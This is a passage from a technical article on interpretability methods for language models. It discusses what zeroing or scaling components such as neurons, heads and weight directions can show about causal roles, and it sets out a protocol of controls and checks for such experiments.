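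Zeroing neuron 2,123 alone or forcing it on changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Its switching marks the tokens where the layer matters most but does not cause the difference. Balogh did not find the same clean pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but he tested neurons with the same index numbers, which have no particular relation to those in the small model. The larger models may have similar groups elsewhere.

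His experiments removed the layer completely and did not vary α. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, comes closer to a response curve. Tuomi took the average residual stream vector at a layer's input in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and scaled only the part of the stream that points along this average. With $\hat m$ as the average direction at unit length, the altered stream is

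$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)(x \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m$$

This experiment scaled a direction to which many components contribute, not the output of one component. It left the first 16 token positions unchanged, which protects the attention sink. The table gives the KL divergence after scaling at each of three layers and the change in the share of layer 10's neurons with activations above 0.5. That share was about 1% in the unaltered model.

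| α | Change in neurons firing, layer 10 (percentage points) | KL, layer 6 | KL, layer 10 | KL, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.6 | 1.427 | 0.519 | 0.274 |
| 0.5 | +2.3 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.110 |

Firing falls steadily as α increases, because the average direction keeps most neurons below their thresholds. At layer 10, this direction contributes −1.23 to the median neuron's input, compared with −0.02 from the neuron's bias. Weakening the direction brings many neurons closer to firing, while strengthening it has little effect because almost all of them are already off. The curve has no single threshold, presumably because neurons cross their thresholds at different values of α.

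The KL divergence is necessarily lowest at α = 1, but it grows very differently below and above that point. If it grew with the square of the change in α, it would be four times as large for full removal as for halving. It is 30 times as large at layer 6 and 13 times as large at layer 10. Much of the damage from removal therefore occurs below α = 0.5, where firing also increases fastest. Amplifying from α = 1.5 to 2 multiplies the divergence by between 3.3 and 5.5, which is much closer to four.

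Normalisation explains some of this asymmetry. If the average direction accounts for a third of the stream's length, removing it lowers its share after normalisation from 0.33 to 0, while doubling it raises the share to 0.58. These two changes are too similar in size to account for layer 6, where removal harmed predictions 26 times as much as doubling did.

Tuomi also tested whether the effect came from the direction or from the stream's length. Replacing the average direction at layer 10 with a random one of the same strength increased firing by 7.8 points, almost as much as removing it did. Replacing it with the average direction from layer 18, which points nearly the same way, increased firing by only 0.3 points. The steady response to α also appeared in Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The replacement test covered only one layer of Phi-2.

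A single component usually contributes only a small part of this direction's strength. In Phi-2, the largest contributor is the first block, which supplies 28% of it at layer 8. If the other layers contributed as usual, zeroing the first block would be like setting α to about 0.7 for this direction, and Tuomi's figures show little damage even at 0.5. Losing the average direction is therefore unlikely to explain on its own why removing the first block ruins a model's predictions.

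## What gradual and abrupt effects allow one to conclude

A response curve shows how a model's output changed when an experimenter scaled one component. Researchers usually also want to conclude what the component computes, whether it matters, or whether the model makes a decision there. These conclusions require premises that the curve doesn't establish, and some of those premises are false.

### Necessity, sufficiency and degree of contribution

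A component is necessary for a prediction if the prediction fails without it, even though the rest of the model can still adjust to the removal. It is sufficient if the prediction survives when the experimenter keeps that component and replaces the others with something uninformative. Its degree of contribution is the amount it adds to a chosen measure, such as a logit difference.

Suppose three components add 5, 3 and 1 to the correct token's logit, a rival token's logit is fixed at 5.5, and there is no compensation or normalisation. The correct token ranks above the rival with a logit of 9. Removing the component that adds 5 leaves 4, so that component is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because 5 alone is below 5.5. The component that adds 3 is neither necessary nor sufficient, although it supplies a third of the logit.

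Lowering the rival's logit to 2.5 leaves the three contributions unchanged, but no component is necessary any more, and the components that add 5 and 3 are each sufficient. Whether a component is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the competing tokens' logits on a given prompt, as well as on the component.

Scaling can show how much a component contributes when zeroing can't. With the rival at 5.5, the correct token leads by 3.5, so a component that adds $d$ has its flip point at $\alpha^* = 1 - 3.5/d$. The flip points for the three components are therefore 0.3, −0.17 and −2.5. Zeroing either of the two weaker components leaves the top token unchanged, but their flip points show that one contributes more than the other.

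Kadem and Zheng describe two older criteria for a faithful explanation that resemble these tests. Removing the components that are important according to the explanation should do substantial harm, and removing the unimportant ones should do little. Both criteria assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present, but Kadem and Zheng point out that this is often false in neural networks.

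### Does losing a behaviour show what computes it?

If zeroing a component destroys a behaviour, that does not prove the component computes it, because behaviours also disappear for reasons other than the removal of whatever computes them.

Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first feed-forward layer strongly influences the output whatever the task, so they disregard the large effects in the first three layers when they look for where the model recalls facts. A researcher who tested only factual prompts might wrongly conclude that the model stores its facts there. The same caution applies when other models collapse after some early layers are removed, since those layers may mainly supply large, nearly constant values.

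The best reply is that removing a component that every task needs should harm every task, so damage to a single task suggests a more specific role. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, reports such damage in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model that had to label photographs of scenes as happy, sad, fearful or neutral. Zhou zeroed 256 feed-forward neurons that responded distinctively to fearful scenes. The model's accuracy on fearful scenes fell by 12.9 percentage points, or 9 of 70 test images, while its accuracy on the other three classes changed by half a point on average.

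Selective damage rules out a general breakdown, but it doesn't show that the neurons compute whether a scene is fearful. The model might have become worse at telling fearful scenes from others, or merely less ready to answer "fear". Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using false alarms as well as correct detections. If $H$ is the share of fearful scenes that the model calls fearful, $F$ is the share of other scenes that it calls fearful, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

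$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The index $d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of scene, and $c$ measures how much evidence it needs to answer "fear".

Zhou used these measures in a second task, in which the same model judged from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings were unsafe. Adding a steering vector for fear to the residual stream raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model called unsafe from 27% to 76%. The criterion $c$ fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and $d'$ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The model became more likely to call any building unsafe, but no better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones.

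Zeroing can mislead in the same way if it removes a constant output that favours one answer. A better test is to insert the component's output from a matched prompt that has a different answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager", which should be followed by "is", and "The managers", which should be followed by "are". If a component encodes the number of the subject, inserting its output from the plural prompt into the singular one should make "are" more likely, and the reverse swap should make "is" more likely. We would not expect general damage to grammar to produce both shifts.

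Even a successful swap shows only that the component carries the subject's number, which an earlier component may have computed. To find where the model computes it, the researcher has to repeat the swap on the earlier components that feed this one.

### Does a null result show that a component is unimportant?

The opposite inference is that a component is unimportant if zeroing it changes nothing. This assumes that removing anything important to a result would change the result. Philosophers have debated this assumption for decades as part of the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 version, an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Mueller argues that interpretability research relies on this kind of theory without questioning it and therefore has the same problems.

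Suppose a hospital's lights run on mains electricity, and a generator starts if the mains fail. The mains power the lights, but the lights would stay on without them. Philosophers call this preemption. They call it overdetermination if the mains and the generator both run and either alone could power the lights.

Doubts about preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Hitchcock (2007) writes that many authors, though not Lewis, also treat overdetermination as a counterexample to the idea that effects must depend on their causes. He finds none of the attempted solutions entirely satisfactory.

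Language models contain both arrangements. The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble the generator, although they contribute a little even when nothing is damaged. When two heads each saturate the same neuron, they overdetermine its activation. Mueller concludes that experiments on one component at a time will systematically miss a cause when a similar one acts at the same time.

For pruning, a researcher could rightly reply that importance simply means making a difference, because a head can be removed if the model predicts equally well without it. But that definition doesn't help someone who wants to know how the intact model reached its prediction, just as an electrician can't tell what is powering the lights from knowing that the building has a generator.

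A graded measure can reveal effects behind some null results. In Lewis's later theory, as Mueller summarises it, a cause can influence how or when an event occurs, not only whether it does. Similarly, measuring a language model's logit difference instead of its top token reveals components whose removal narrows the top token's lead without reversing it. This measure doesn't reveal a component if a backup fully compensates for its removal.

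If other components may act as backups for the removed one, the researcher has to freeze them at their original outputs and repeat the removal. Lewis's original theory of causation dealt with backups in a comparable way, by allowing a cause to act through a chain of dependences. For example, when a building's backup generator is idle, the lights depend on the current in the mains cable, and that current depends on the mains.

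However, chains of dependence can mislead. In a well-known example that Mueller retells, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Erasure in a language model is similar, because a later component cancels what an early one adds. A researcher who traced the dependences link by link could wrongly credit the early component with an output that it leaves unchanged.

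Mueller gives two conditions, from the work of Joseph Halpern, that together guarantee a chain from A through B to C: A can force B to take any of its possible values, and every path from A to C passes through B. Heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many of them influence B at once and the residual stream provides many paths around B. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret easily.

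Requiring every component to affect the output causes the opposite error, missing components that contribute to intermediate steps. Earlier researchers had used sparse autoencoders to study how Pythia 70M continues a numbered list. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but no earlier features that led to it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the next token, and found features that detect particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. Mueller also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which were common in the sample and may have little to do with counting. Measuring intermediate quantities therefore reveals components that the output measure misses, but makes the explanation longer and less tidy.

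### Removing components together

Removing two components together shows whether their separate results are a fair guide to what they do jointly. If $D$ is the damage from a removal, the interaction between components A and B is

$$I = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

If A and B are backups for each other, removing either does little and removing both does a lot, so $I$ is positive. If a computation needs both, removing either destroys it and removing the other has no further effect, so $I$ is negative. If A and B act independently, $I$ is zero, provided the measure has no upper or lower limit.

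The limit matters in an experiment from *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, by Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026). They edited weights instead of outputs, using a singular value decomposition to delete the 1% of directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. They did this in nine layers of Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then all together. The unedited model solved 57.8% of the GSM8K problems.

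| Layer edited | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 |
| 17 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 14.7 |
| 19 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 21.2 |
| 21 | 7.6 |
| 22 | 18.9 |
| 23 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 11.4 |
| Sum of the nine | 99.5 |
| All nine edited together | 34.3 |

The joint edit lowered the score by about a third of the sum of the drops from the separate edits. Shihab and colleagues list redundancy, a shared bottleneck later in the model and the bounded range of the score as possible explanations, but don't choose among them.

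A floor on accuracy must explain a large part of the gap, because a score of 57.8 can't fall by 99.5 points. One can estimate how large by assuming that each edit breaks correct answers at random, independently of the other edits, and never repairs a wrong one. The share of correct answers that survive all nine edits is then the product of the nine separate survival rates:

$$\prod_{i=16}^{24}\left(1 - \frac{D_i}{57.8}\right) \approx 0.14$$

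This corresponds to a fall of about 50 points. At the other extreme, if every edit broke only problems that the edit to layer 20 also broke, the joint fall would be 21.2 points. The observed fall of 34.3 points is between the two, so the floor accounts for most of the gap, and the rest suggests that different edits tend to break the same problems.

This overlap could mean that the nine layers take part in one computation, which fails when any of them fails. It could also mean that almost any disturbance makes the model get certain problems wrong. Comparing the problems that each edit breaks with those that random edits of the same size break would help distinguish these explanations.

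Compensation is a less natural explanation, because it usually makes the damage from a joint edit exceed the sum of the damages from separate edits. This happened when researchers zeroed the name movers in GPT-2 small together with their backups. When the experimenter edits one layer, the other eight are intact and can make up for some of the damage, but the joint edit weakens all nine. Compensation could produce the observed result only if unedited layers responded disproportionately to the larger disturbance.

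The figures shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of zeroing nine layers, because every edited layer still adds an output to the residual stream. Removing those outputs entirely would probably do far more harm. Strangely, editing any single even-numbered layer did more harm than editing any single odd-numbered one, although all the layers in Llama 3.1 share one design. It would be worth repeating the experiment before reading much into the differences between neighbouring layers.

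### Does a gradual response show a graded quantity?

A steady change in the model's output as α rises does not by itself show that the component carries a quantity that comes in degrees, such as confidence. That conclusion also depends on two assumptions, either of which may be false: that the change is steady on each prompt, and that scaling the component's output imitates the way it normally varies.

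Take ten prompts on which the model gives a wrong answer at α = 0 and the right answer at α = 1. On each prompt the answer changes abruptly, at a flip point of 0.05 for the first prompt, 0.15 for the next, and so on up to 0.95. The average accuracy at a given α is the share of prompts whose flip point the experimenter has already passed:

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{10}\,\#\{\,i : \alpha_i^* \le \alpha\,\}$$

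At α = 0.1 one prompt has flipped, at α = 0.2 two have, and at α = 1 all ten have. Measured in steps of 0.1, the average over prompts rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Finer steps show a staircase that stays within 0.05 of that line. The average rises gradually because the flip points are spread out, even though each prompt flips abruptly.

If the probability of the right answer equals α on each of ten other prompts, their average is the same straight line. But at α = 0.5, the first group has five right answers and five wrong ones, while every prompt in the second group has a probability of 0.5. Plotting a separate curve for each prompt shows this difference, which the average hides.

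Shihab and colleagues report a curve that must be an average of this kind. They scaled the strongest 1% of directions in the query and key matrices of the same nine Llama layers by a factor β instead of deleting them.

| β | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 |
| 0.5 | 46.8 |
| 0.25 | 38.6 |
| 0 | 32.7 |

Accuracy falls smoothly, but the model gives one answer per problem and each answer is either right or wrong. The curve therefore consists entirely of abrupt changes on individual problems, a net 331 of them out of 1,319. It doesn't reveal whether the underlying logits changed gradually. (Halving β is also not the same as halving a component's output. The attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so part of each score changes with β².)

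A gradual curve on a single prompt is better evidence, but the scaling itself may still create the gradation. Suppose a head adds the vector $v$ when a name has already appeared in the text and adds nothing otherwise. Multiplying its output by 0.5 produces $0.5v$, which the head never produces on its own. If later layers respond in proportion, the logits move half as far, and the response curve is a straight line even though the head's signal has only two values.

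The curve is evidence that the later layers would use intermediate values if they received any. To check whether the component supplies such values, a researcher can, without any intervention, record its output on many ordinary prompts and measure how far each output extends along the direction in question. Two tight clusters suggest a yes-or-no signal. If the values spread continuously, the researcher can insert real intermediate outputs from other prompts and see whether the prediction follows them. If it does, there is good reason to think the component carries a graded quantity.

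### Does an abrupt response show a discrete decision?

A smooth process can produce an abrupt curve, so an abrupt curve alone doesn't show that the underlying process is abrupt. In the three-token model, the most probable token switches at α = 0.5 even though every logit changes smoothly. The jump appears because the curve reports only which token is most probable.

Longer answers can exaggerate the effect. If one early token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may change completely. Shihab and colleagues mention a related, unsettled debate about whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly during training do so partly because researchers measure them with all-or-nothing scores.

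The same caution applies to Zhou's neurons. When Zhou scaled their activations to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 times normal, most of the loss in recognising fearful scenes appeared only near zero. This might reflect a threshold in the model. However, the score counts only top answers, and the total loss was nine images. If "fear" started well ahead of the other labels on those images, a steady decline in its logit would also change the answer only near zero. The logit differences for the nine images at each scale factor would distinguish the two explanations.

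Some abrupt changes originate inside the model, as when softmax shifts a head's attention or a mixture-of-experts model switches networks. To find such a change, a researcher should look for a jump in the logit difference, then measure again with smaller steps around it. On a continuous curve, the change between neighbouring measurements shrinks as the steps get smaller, while at a true discontinuity the jump stays the same size. In the earlier example of a head whose attention shifts between two tokens, the largest change in attention weight between neighbouring measurements is 0.23 with steps of 0.1, 0.12 with steps of 0.05, and 0.025 with steps of 0.01, so the curve is continuous.

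A steep internal response does not by itself establish a decision, because ordinary prompts may never reach the steep part of the curve. In the attention example, if the component's strength on ordinary prompts varies only between 0.9 and 1.1 times its usual value, the attention weight stays above 0.98 and the head never switches. The word "decision" fits when ordinary prompts fall on both sides of the steep part and the prediction differs between the two sides.

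### A test protocol

These counterexamples suggest checks for scaling experiments. The simplest is to run the altered program with α = 1 and confirm that its logits are identical to the unaltered model's. Zhou did this, and the logits matched to the last bit. Eight runs of the unaltered model also gave the same prediction for every building, so random variation between runs could not explain any later change. Shihab and colleagues had to allow small rounding differences because they took each weight matrix apart and rebuilt it. They discarded any result whose check failed, which guards against errors such as editing the wrong rows in a model whose heads share keys and values.

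A factor wrongly placed just before an output normalisation would also pass the check at α = 1. A second check at α = 0.5 should therefore confirm that the vector added to the residual stream is half its original length.

The experimenter should choose the scale factors before looking at the results. Shihab and colleagues fixed their five values of β in advance. Zhou chose steering strengths on one set of images and kept them unchanged for the buildings. Zhou also set limits to reject strengths that broke the model. Average accuracy across the classes had to stay above 85% of its original value, and the target emotion could make up at most 80% of the answers. These limits excluded misleading successes. At four times the chosen strength, the model answered "fear" on 60% of images instead of 5%, but this average accuracy fell from 61% to 37%.

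For each prompt, the experimenter should record the whole curve, including the logit difference, the probability and the top token. The individual flip points are also worth reporting, since they can't be recovered from an average.

A size-matched random control tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Instead of scaling a component's output $c$, which adds $(\alpha-1)c$ to the stream, the experimenter adds a vector of the same length in a random direction $u$ of length 1:

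$$r' = r + a + m + |\alpha - 1|\,\lVert c \rVert\, u$$

The controls in Zhou's study show how much this can add. To check the effect of zeroing the 256 neurons, Zhou zeroed four other kinds of set:

- the same number of random neurons
- random neurons with the same distribution across layers
- neurons with similar average activation
- neurons chosen by repeating the whole selection procedure with shuffled emotion labels

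Each kind of control had 20 random draws. None of the 80 sets lowered recognition of fearful scenes as much as the selected neurons did, and the average loss was about half a percentage point. The shuffled labels are the most demanding control, because a selection procedure can find neurons that look important by chance.

In the buildings task, the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings called unsafe by 49 percentage points. A random direction of the same length raised it by 5 points, and a happiness direction raised it by 3. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the change in readiness to call buildings unsafe. But the random direction lowered $d'$ by 0.60, slightly more than the 0.49 for fear, so the loss of discrimination may have nothing to do with fear.

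The evidence from the buildings is thinner than the evidence from the emotion images. There were only 65 buildings, and the fall of 0.60 in $d'$ came entirely from two false alarms among the 28 that were not unsafe. Zhou tried one random direction at the chosen strength and five at twice that strength. If $k$ of $n$ random draws have an effect at least as large as the real one, Zhou's estimate of the p-value is

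$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+n}$$

With five draws the p-value can't go below 0.17, and with 20 it can't go below 0.048. An experimenter needs more draws to report a smaller one.

Random directions are also a weak control, because in a stream with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to most directions that later layers respond to. Shihab and colleagues found that deletion lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five benchmarks by 22.8 points, while random edits of the same size and rank lowered it by 3.1. When they kept the strength of the deleted directions but pointed them elsewhere, the score fell by 7.0 points. Another component's output, rescaled to the right length, would be a stricter control for a scaling experiment because the model produces such vectors.

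The protocol also needs a second replacement value, because zero and the mean give different results. Zhang and Nanda found a related problem when they corrupted the prompt and then restored one component at a time. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small normally helps the model detect a repeated name. The head appeared to harm the prediction when they corrupted the name with random noise, but not when they replaced it with another name. The noise had disrupted the head's attention, so the apparent harm was a product of the corruption. Mueller notes that zero is sometimes the natural choice for units that are normally at zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

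Finally, the experimenter should measure the curve again with later components frozen at their original outputs, and then with the divisor of the final normalisation frozen as well. These runs expose compensation and can also locate the source of a jump. If freezing one component removes the jump, that component was producing it. With everything frozen, the logits must follow a straight line, apart from rounding, so any bend points to a mistake in the code.

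Zhou ran a coarse version of this test. The model first wrote a description of each building, then judged the building's safety from that description, similar cases and inspection rules. Steering the model along the fear direction only while it wrote the description produced 94% of the full effect. Steering it only during the judgement, with the description and all other text held fixed, produced 6%. The fear direction therefore acted mainly by changing what the model wrote about the building, which the experiment could not have shown without holding the text fixed.

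A component's role on one set of prompts may not extend to another, so Mueller recommends testing on held-out data that differ from the original in controlled ways. For example, zeroing the neurons that Zhou found impaired the recognition of fearful scenes, but zeroing or doubling them changed the share of unsafe buildings called unsafe by only 3 percentage points, about as much as zeroing unrelated neurons did. The neurons were necessary for the task on which Zhou found them, but these tests gave no evidence that the direction that changed the judgement of buildings depended on them.
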